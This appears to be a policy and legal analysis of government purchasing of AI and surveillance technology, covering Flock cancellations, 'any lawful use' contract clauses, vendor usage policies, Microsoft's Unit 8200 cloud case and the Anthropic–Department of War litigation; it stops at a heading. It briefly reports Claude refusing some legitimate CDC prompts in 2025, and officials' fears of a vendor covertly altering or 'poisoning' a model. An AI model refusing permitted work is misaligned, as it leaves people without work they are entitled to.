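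The council in Mountain View, California, voted unanimously in February 2026 to end its Flock contract after learning of unauthorised access (Lee, 2026, *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras*). Boston, Flagstaff and Santa Clara were among the cities that had suspended or ended contracts by March (Gioino, 2026, *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock*). San Diego's council approved its plate readers in 2023 against the advice of the city's privacy board, then voted unanimously to shut them off in November 2026 (DeFlock The USA, 2026, *San Diego Ends Flock Contract*).

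The number of cancellations depends on who is counting:

- NPR found at least 30 cities that had cancelled or switched off Flock cameras between early 2025 and February 2026.
- DeFlock, an open-source tracker, counted more than 90 places from January 2025, including some that had turned down a proposed deal. The figure comes from Breached.Company, a security blog.
- Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, counted 214 cities and counties since 2021. TechSpot reports that 90 of them left in August 2026 alone, four times as many as in July.

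All three figures come from or through critics of the company, but people can now check them against a public database kept by the Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm that also opposes the cameras. Even the highest count equals only about 4% of Flock's customer base of more than 5,000 police agencies, though it counts places rather than agencies.

Cancelling a contract does not necessarily end the surveillance. Denver dropped Flock and then awarded a licence-plate contract to Axon, another police technology company, in March 2026. This may be an improvement if the new contract restricts data sharing, but it changes very little if the terms are similar. A department with no cameras can also ask a neighbouring force to search for a plate. Some cities struggle to leave Flock, as Charles (2026) describes in *City Votes to Cancel Flock Surveillance Cameras. The Company Just Ignores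 Them*. Others, such as Dunwoody in Georgia, have kept the cameras, which are popular with police for solving crimes.

City councils have switched off systems in daily use within weeks of a scandal, which courts have rarely done. They didn't have to show that anyone had broken the law or that a particular driver had been harmed. Most didn't need a surveillance ordinance either, since a council that controls the budget can stop paying. State governments can go further than any one city. The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* reports that Texas and Florida significantly restricted the use of Flock within two weeks of each other in 2026.

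Federal agencies have no equivalent of a town council. Congress controls their budgets, but it rarely votes on a single software contract.

### "Any lawful use" clauses

A government can also use its buying power to remove limits on AI. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, signed an AI strategy memorandum for the US military (Department of War, 2026). It requires the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave officials 180 days, until early July, to add "any lawful use" language to all of the department's contracts for AI services.

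Vendors normally attach a usage policy that lists what customers may not do with the product. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the law is the only limit, and the government is the first to judge what the law allows. For example, a vendor could not rely on the contract to stop its model from analysing the phone location data that the Defense Intelligence Agency buys without a warrant.

The clause has a good argument in its favor. An elected government has a better claim than a software company to decide how to defend the country, and a commander can't depend on a tool that its maker might restrict halfway through an operation. The argument would be stronger if detailed laws governed military AI. M-25-21 leaves national security systems largely to the department's own policies, and Hegseth ordered officials in his memorandum to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his directives.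 The department can therefore rewrite many of the rules that remain once the vendor's limits are gone.

Other parts of the memorandum weaken the ordinary conditions of purchase. The department wants the newest models in use within 30 days of public release, and makes this a "primary procurement criterion", which leaves little time for acceptance tests. A "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The department also tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that a model does something its users did not intend.

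Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* explains that a June 2026 presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directs defence and intelligence officials to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The White House is using its power as a customer to discipline suppliers, the same power San Diego's council used to stop surveillance.

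### The clause for civilian agencies

Civilian buyers came close to adopting the same language. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can order from, so its standard terms apply to purchases across much of the government. It published a draft AI clause in March 2026, soon after Anthropic refused the military's terms. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes that dispute as background to the draft.

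The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government a licence to use a vendor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the system from refusing to "produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies. Vendors would not have had to retrain their models, which left it unclear what would happen if a model had learned to refuse during training. An agency and a vendor could have agreed on a narrower licence for a particular order, but the vendor would have had to bargain for it.

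The same draft gave the government strong oversight of vendors but placed few limits on agencies. Vendors had to supply an audit trail summarising the steps between a question and its answer, hand over the documents agencies need for their impact assessments, and keep government data out of their training sets. The government could run its own tests on the system at any time.

After industry objected, GSA issued a revised draft in June that limited the licence to the purposes and scope of each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). But the draft also spared vendors from disclosing source code, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or trade secrets, the kind of material the Houston teachers had needed. The government's right to run tests partly makes up for this, because a tester can find out whether a model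 treats groups differently without reading its code. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* adds that the new draft would cover all contracts GSA administers, not just its main catalogue.

The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes its terms and gives no sign that the "any lawful" licence returned, so the civilian rules appear not to go as far as the military's. The clause still overrides any vendor policy or terms of service that contradict it, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The government can also suspend its use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed this only until the vendor had fixed a performance problem.

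The government may test models for bias, truthfulness and safety, and for "unsolicited ideological content". *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, didn't know exactly what that phrase meant and worried that officials could use it to turn away vendors whose content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version left less room for political pressure than the drafts, but still left some. Both views are reasonable, since the term is vague and only the government gets to interpret it.

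Vendors must also tell the government within seven days if a change to a model materially weakens its safety guardrails. This warning is useful if the agency wants the guardrails. But published accounts of the clause don't mention any duty for the agency to tell anyone else, so an agency that finds the guardrails a nuisance may be able to keep the notice to itself.

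## Usage policies set by AI vendors

Even when a government accepts a vendor's usage policy, someone still has to notice violations. Suppose a policy bans mass surveillance, and an intelligence service asks an AI model to summarise ten thousand private phone calls, one request at a time. Each request looks like ordinary office work. To recognise the breach, the vendor would have to see the requests together and know whose calls they were.

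Vendors can limit what a customer does in four ways: put limits in the contract, train the model to refuse, monitor how the customer uses it, or cut off the service. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains how far each of these limited the US military's use of Claude, the AI model supplied by the American company Anthropic.

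### What each limit needs in order to work

Contract terms can cover any use that a lawyer can describe, including uses that software can't recognise. The terms work if the customer keeps its word, or if the vendor learns of a breach and is willing to confront a large customer. Anthropic's policy for the Department of War was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

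Nobody has to monitor a model trained to refuse forbidden uses, so this limit can work even on a secret network that the vendor can't reach. But the model has to recognise a forbidden use from what the user types, and it would probably miss the ten thousand phone calls. It can also refuse legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Government customers can also avoid a model they find too restrictive. The department and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before anyone uses it in operations, and they can turn it down.

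Monitoring requires access to the customer's requests or a record of them. Anthropic's commercial safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. In Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the safeguard only records a risk score for each prompt and can't change what the model does. Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the prompts. It's reasonable for a military to keep its plans from a private company, but the scores could still help an inspector general with security clearance decide which uses to investigate, as long as the department keeps them.

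A vendor can cut off a customer only if it controls the computers that run the service and its contract lets it use that control. A cloud company can disable an account, but Anthropic can't "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the department has installed it. It could only decline to supply the next model, a threat that is weak at first but grows as the installed model falls behind competing models.

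With Claude Gov, then, the ban on mass surveillance depended almost entirely on the department's promise to respect it.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of American operations against Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that US Central Command was using Palantir's Maven Smart System to generate and rank targets and to help match weapons to them. Maven uses Claude along with other AI tools.

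In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," he told Bloomberg. He said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because he thought the military had followed the company's principle that a human makes the final decision.

The Next Web objects that Amodei can't know whether anyone followed the principle if he doesn't know how the military used the model. He may have had good general reasons to believe it was followed, such as what he knew of the military's procedures, but he had no way to check.

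The policy would have been a weak safeguard even if he could. An officer who approves a list of targets compiled by software is making the final decision, however briefly the officer looks at each one. Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how carefully anyone examined the school, because many teams work at once and planners choose some targets long in advance. But a ban on autonomous weapons doesn't require careful examination. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, made a similar point at a workshop: "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?"

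A vendor that can't see how a customer uses its model can still ask. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic enquired about Claude's role in an earlier military raid, and that a Palantir executive took the enquiry as disapproval and reported it to the Pentagon. Anthropic denied raising any concerns with partners outside routine technical discussions. The Pentagon later listed the alleged questioning among its reasons for treating the company as a security risk, which will probably discourage other vendors from asking.

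Legislators have also struggled to get answers. According to Amnesty International USA, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would limit Secretary of War Pete Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the Pentagon's investigation of the strike.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft had more control over its customer than Anthropic had over its own, because the data was on Microsoft's servers. In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew news site Local Call, revealed that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Unit 8200 does roughly the same work as the American NSA. Before it moved to Azure, it could store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. After the move,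 its goal was to store "a million calls an hour", according to several Israeli sources.

The reporters relied on leaked documents and eleven sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though some of the data may have belonged to other units. Three intelligence sources said the army had used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza. Several sources also said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Microsoft replied that it had never known about the surveillance.

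Three months earlier, after interviewing dozens of employees and reading documents, Microsoft (2025) had announced that it had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms. It admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. But the recordings were on Azure, so these limits do not explain why the review missed them.

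A better explanation is that Microsoft does not read customers' files, even when investigating those customers. It hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review, which examined only Microsoft's own records, such as accounts, emails and internal documents. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that these records supported parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

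This promise of privacy is worth keeping, because a hospital or a newspaper would not want its cloud provider to search its files whenever somebody made an accusation. But it means a cloud company will usually learn of a serious breach from outsiders or its own staff. One intelligence source said executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to be told what the unit was storing, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out".

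Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli defense ministry's subscriptions, including some storage and AI services used by one unit. It gave the ministry a chance to show it had complied with the terms. The Israeli military kept its other Microsoft services. Campaigners quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military’s access to some cloud services* (2025) complained that the company had cut off only a small part of what it supplied.

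The surveillance probably continued elsewhere. Fifty days passed between the first report and the cut-off. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* repeats the Guardian's report that the unit quickly moved up to 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Netherlands after the story appeared, possibly to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the military answered questions about this. The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* quotes Israeli military officials as saying the unit had backed up its data beforehand and lost nothing.

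The affair changed Microsoft more than it changed Unit 8200. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that the head of the company's Israeli subsidiary left in May 2026, after an internal investigation into whether local managers had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Azure. Microsoft closed the inquiry in June. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company promises stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts and a new channel for employees to report concerns anonymously.

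Microsoft will also re-examine how it manages employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. This may be the most useful of the changes, because such an employee may know what a customer is doing but be forbidden to tell headquarters. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) points out that the inquiry ended without anyone at Microsoft or Covington looking at the data.

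### Contracts that forbid a cut-off

Israel had already barred two of Microsoft's competitors from doing the same. Google and Amazon won a US$1.2 billion Israeli cloud contract, called Project Nimbus, in 2021. According to The Wire, an Indian news site that republished a second investigation by the same three outlets, leaked finance ministry documents show that the contract forbids both companies to restrict Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service. A company that restricted Israel's use would face heavy financial penalties and a lawsuit. Israeli officials had foreseen that employees, shareholders or foreign courts might press the companies to withdraw.

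They had also planned for the possibility that a foreign court would secretly order a company to hand over Israeli data. If a gag order prevented the company from telling Israel, it would have to identify the country by paying the Israeli government a sum based on that country's dialling code, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) or 3,900 for Italy (+39). Google said it was false to imply that it was involved in anything illegal, and Amazon said it had no processes for getting round confidentiality obligations. Neither company said whether it had ever used the code.

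The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) found that Google's general terms do not cover the deal, although Google has repeatedly said that Nimbus customers agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy. According to The Wire, Google and Israel agreed on an "adjusted" set of policies. A vendor's published usage policy can therefore be a poor guide to what a government customer has promised.

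| Terms | Surveillance | Weapons and physical harm | What the vendor can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy for the Department of War, early 2026 | No mass surveillance of Americans | No lethal autonomous warfare | Can't see prompts or shut down an installed model |
| Microsoft's standard terms | No mass surveillance of civilians | No use that "inflicts harm" or affects people in ways the law prohibits | Can disable cloud services, but doesn't inspect customers' content |
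| Google and Amazon's Nimbus contract, according to leaked documents | Any use that is legal in Israel, with no restrictions on the type of data | Any use that is legal in Israel | May not suspend service |
| "Any lawful use" clause, required in all Department of War AI contracts | Anything lawful | Anything lawful | Can't rely on its usage policy |

Anthropic's ban on surveillance protected only Americans, while Microsoft's covers civilians anywhere, so Microsoft could apply it to Palestinians. Microsoft's ban on harm is harder to interpret. Taken literally, it would stop an army from using Azure to plan any attack. If it covers only harm that the law prohibits, it adds little to an "any lawful use" clause.

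The last row of the table matters most for OpenAI, Google and xAI, which all won agreements with the department in mid-2025, as Anthropic did. Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum ordered officials to put the clause into their contracts too. A vendor might still negotiate some technical protection, but a safeguard on a secret network is only useful if somebody outside the agency can tell whether it works. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal in February 2026 that reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". He runs a competing company, so he is not neutral, but the facts about Claude Gov also give some reason to doubt that the layer would work.

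Vendors can also loosen their policies without pressure from a contract. In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build weapons or to build surveillance tools that violate international norms. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use before it refused to drop the last two.

### Amazon's halt to police face recognition

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon stopped letting police use Rekognition, its face recognition software, for one year. It said it hoped this would give Congress time to pass a law. Congress did not pass one, and in 2021 Amazon extended the halt indefinitely. It made an exception for organisations that search for missing children and victims of trafficking.

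Other large companies took similar steps that week. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition altogether, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law regulated it. These companies gave up little revenue, since police face recognition was a tiny part of their business.

Specialist suppliers had more to lose from stopping and kept selling. Clearview AI continued to sell to American police, and the Japanese company NEC continued to supply the software that South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police use in Britain. The halt did keep Amazon, with its enormous reach among public bodies, out of a growing market, and may have kept prices higher or slowed adoption in some places. But police departments could still buy the technology from others, and the arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio in Kentucky came four years after the halt.

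### Rozenshtein's account of technology companies

The idea that companies can restrain state surveillance is older than today's AI industry. In *Surveillance Intermediaries*, Rozenshtein (2018) argued that scholars had overlooked the power that companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook have because government surveillance depends on their cooperation. His best-known example is Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California.

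Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, summarises three techniques that Rozenshtein identified:

- changing the technology in ways the government dislikes, for instance by encrypting messages so that the company can't read them;
- lobbying for different laws and policies;
- insisting on every procedural requirement, and going to court when the government asks for too much.

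Companies resist government demands for user data partly from conviction and partly because customers prefer a phone that the police can't easily open. But they also cooperate often. *Developments in the Law* (2018), a Harvard Law Review response to Rozenshtein, reports that Google received 16,823 requests for user data in six months and Twitter received 2,111. Each company produced at least some information in about 80% of cases. These figures suggest that companies resist only occasionally, mostly when a demand is unusual or a public fight would help their reputation. They don't refute Rozenshtein, because many of the requests were presumably lawful and reasonable.

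Berger applies the same account to Microsoft, which supplied storage for a surveillance programme and later withdrew it. He argues that companies have a special responsibility in national security because agencies rarely restrain themselves and courts tend to defer to the government. The record of intelligence oversight in several democracies supports much of this, although courts and inspectors have sometimes been more effective than he suggests.

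The account fits AI vendors less well, for two reasons. First, Apple's customers were the phones' owners, so protecting their privacy helped it sell phones. When an intelligence service buys an AI model, the people whose messages it reads pay the vendor nothing, so the vendor's financial interest usually favours the government. Second, Microsoft's case was unusual because the data was in Europe, where the company reportedly feared legal and regulatory trouble, and because its employees and some of its investors were protesting.

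The FBI had few alternatives to Apple when it wanted to unlock an iPhone, though it eventually paid another company to break in. A government that wants a language model or cloud storage can choose among several suppliers.

### Whether another vendor will take the contract

At a meeting in February 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Israel reportedly planned to move its intercepted calls from Microsoft to Amazon, and Globes reports estimates that Israeli defence units have since moved much of their other cloud work to Amazon and Google. When Amazon stopped selling face recognition, police forces could buy it from other companies. In each case the government had another supplier ready or could find one. The digital rights group EFF urged Google and Amazon to address the risks of Nimbus and says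 neither has taken meaningful action.

The objection is strong, but refusal can still have some effect. Changing suppliers takes time, especially when staff have built other tools on top of a model. The Department of War allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that the model had "exquisite capabilities". A vendor whose product is clearly better can therefore cause a government some difficulty by refusing, at least until a competitor catches up. A refusal can also inform the public. Microsoft's decision confirmed parts of a story that the Israeli military had denied by saying that Microsoft was not storing or processing its data.

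If all the leading vendors refused the same use, a government would find it much harder to switch to another supplier. But each vendor would gain a large contract by allowing what the others refuse, and governments can write "any lawful use" into their tenders, as the US military has done. Legislation solves this problem better than corporate policy. Germany's limits on police data analysis, for example, apply whether the software comes from Palantir or from a start-up in Munich.

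Governments can also reasonably object to depending on a company's judgement. The Israel Democracy Institute warns that a corporate compliance team abroad could cut off the intelligence systems that a country relies on in wartime. A vendor could wrongly cut off a lawful and necessary programme, and nobody elected it to make that decision. Limits that both sides agree before the sale are easier to defend than a sudden cut-off, since the government can read them and choose another supplier if it rejects them.

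Berger suggests that American lawmakers could consider giving the federal government a say in how companies decide whether to cut off a customer. That might be sensible when an American company threatens to cut off an ally. But when the customer is a federal agency, the government would have a say in whether a vendor may refuse one of its own agencies.

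## The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War

In early 2026 the US government punished Anthropic for refusing to let the Department of War use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that fire without human involvement. The department could have bought another company's model. Instead it declared Anthropic a risk to national security, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued in two courts, won in one and lost in the other.

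### From negotiation to ultimatum

The government had accepted both limits without complaint for two years. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to US$200 million.

The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum then made that clause compulsory in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

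Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task where a mistake could be so grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. As Claude's manufacturer, Anthropic is well placed to make the argument about reliability, but it has no special authority on gaps in the law.

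The emails stayed polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. But both sides were arguing in public. Amodei called for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI by democracies in a January essay, and he gave the New York Times an interview on the subject in February. Reporters quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

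On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called his concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. That law, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president make companies give priority to national defence orders.

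These threats contradict each other, since one implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the other that the government needs it. The government went ahead with the first, so neither court had to decide whether the Defense Production Act can force a company to supply an AI model on terms it rejects. The government can therefore still threaten to use the Act in a future dispute.

### The orders of 27 February

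On 26 February Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. He gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help.

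Hegseth then directed his department, in his own post, to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customer emails.

Agencies began complying within hours. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on a platform that other agencies use, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything. The National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders.

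The department wrote down its reasons afterwards, in a four-page memo that Michael finished on Monday 2 March. The memo described Anthropic as a "hostile party" that might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Hegseth formally designated the company on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here". Michael probably did not believe his own memo, since he was trying to sign a new contract with the company two days after finishing it.

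### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth made two designations, each under a different law. The first law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010 and lets the department exclude suppliers from its national security systems. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing. Its definition is wider because it covers "any person", not just an adversary, and adds extracting data and "otherwise" manipulating a product.

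Challenges under the laws also go to different courts. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under the 2018 law has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the decision. Anthropic did so on 9 March. The same day, it challenged the § 3252 designation in a federal trial court in San Francisco, where it could also contest Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors.

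On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended all the measures before her, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the D.C. Circuit as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. The court did agree to hear the case quickly.

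### The California ruling

Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August and found for Anthropic on almost everything, including freedom of speech. A company that alleges retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government must then prove that it would have done the same anyway.

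The government argued that Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms would have been reason enough to act against it, even if Amodei had said nothing in public. But Lin noted that nobody in the government had raised a supply chain risk during two years of work under the same restrictions. Hegseth first raised it after the dispute reached the newspapers, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement. In his memo, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Government lawyers then undermined their own argument by saying that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract allowed, which implies that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have spared the company.

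The evidence of motive is strong but less clear-cut than the ruling suggests. In his memo, Michael also gives the contract terms as a reason and says the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on them. Amodei had been writing about the dangers of AI for years without punishment. Because the refusal and the publicity came at the same time, a judge who starts from the contract can infer a different motive from the same documents. Hegseth's post makes that inference harder to defend, since he accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", neither of which is a technical risk.

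Second, Lin found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. Officials who both damage a company's reputation and take away its right to compete for government work generally have to warn it first and let it respond, unless there is an emergency. A warning would have mattered here because Michael's main fear, that Anthropic could reach a model after the department had installed it, was mistaken. The government stopped defending this claim during the case and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" model in future. Lin replied that the department tests each new model and decides when to install it, so it had time to hear the company's response.

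She also found that Hegseth had broken the 2010 law. She read that law as covering covert sabotage, not a supplier's open insistence on a contract term. The law requires the secretary to decide that no less intrusive measure would work, and to explain this to Congress. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees, but they did not discuss any alternative, such as not buying Claude. The department's rules also call for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The government conceded that no law authorised the ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic.

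Anthropic argued that Trump had violated the separation of powers because neither Congress nor the constitution had given him the power to make every agency stop using a product. Lin rejected this argument, partly because the company had cited the relevant purchasing laws only in passing, and a claim that a president exceeded a statute is not by itself a constitutional claim. The rejection may matter later, because a president who gave the same order quietly, for reasons unrelated to anyone's speech, would be harder to challenge.

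The judge set aside Hegseth's order and the designation under the 2010 law, granted a permanent injunction, and refused the government's request for a seven-day delay. But she left the department free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and to choose any vendor.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling and the dissent

Four weeks later, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the designation under the 2018 law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Neomi Rao joined it. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), they found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk the law covers. They considered it the secretary's responsibility to weigh the risks of a new technology.

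On speech, the majority held that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not from what the company said (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). The majority also accepted that Hegseth could act immediately on grounds of urgency (Morse, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

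Judges Katsas and Rao had hinted at their reasoning when they heard the case in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas worried the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". They suggested that an unpredictable product and a vendor the government does not trust could together be enough to justify the label.

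Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering suppliers who might sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it, and wrote that the law's history concerns hostile states, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Her opinion is consistent with what she told the lawyers in May, when she said she could see no "evidence of maliciousness" (Axios, 2026, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*) and called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government).

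The disagreement is partly about how to read "otherwise manipulate", the general phrase at the end of the law's list of threats. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Henderson has the better reading of the phrase. Judges usually interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and sabotage and data theft are things a supplier would hide, whereas a usage restriction is printed in the contract. The words "any person" help the majority, since Congress could have limited the law to foreign enemies and didn't. But they affect only who can pose a risk, not what that person must be likely to do.

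### Evidence, deference and trust

| | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252: risk from an "adversary" | 41 U.S.C. § 4713: risk from "any person" |
| Evidence | A four-page memo whose main fear the government later dropped | "Ample support" for a risk the law covers |
| Deference | Courts owe it on national security, but the government still needs a factual basis | Balancing the risks of new technology is the secretary's job |
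| Trust | Distrust does not turn a stubborn supplier into an adversary | At the hearing, both judges suggested that distrust of an unpredictable product might be enough |
| Speech | Retaliation for public criticism | A response to refused contract terms |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | The secretary could act at once |

Both rulings can technically stand because each concerns a different designation under a different law, but the judges' views of the same events are much harder to reconcile.

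The majority is right that large language models are black boxes. Nobody can fully inspect one, and a test can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. But this is equally true of every model the department might buy from Anthropic's competitors, and in California the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other. Anthropic differed from its competitors in that officials no longer trusted it. They cited its contract terms, its public statements and one executive's question about a military operation. Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that operation.

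Distrust is a good reason not to renew a contract, since a commander should not have to rely on a supplier whose motives he doubts, and no court suggested otherwise. But a designation is too severe a penalty for distrust, because it also excludes the company as a subcontractor and publicly marks it as a danger. If officials can impose it based on distrust alone, a supplier has almost no way to prove them wrong, because the designation no longer depends on anything the supplier has done to its product.

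The government's best answer is that declining to buy Claude would not keep it out of software that other contractors supply. Lin replied that Michael's memo never mentioned this concern and that ordinary purchasing rules already deal with subcontractors. The rule she cited supports her less than she suggests, because it covers only companies that the government has suspended, barred or proposed to bar, and it exempts off-the-shelf products, which might include a standard Claude subscription. The department may have needed another tool for its most sensitive systems, but a contract clause banning Claude from those systems would have been narrower than declaring Anthropic a national security risk.

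In its reasoning on deference, the April order understated what was at stake. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. The measures also affected companies outside the case. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Judges have good reason not to run military purchasing in wartime, but without doing so they could still let a company answer an accusation before the government acts on it.

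### The appeals

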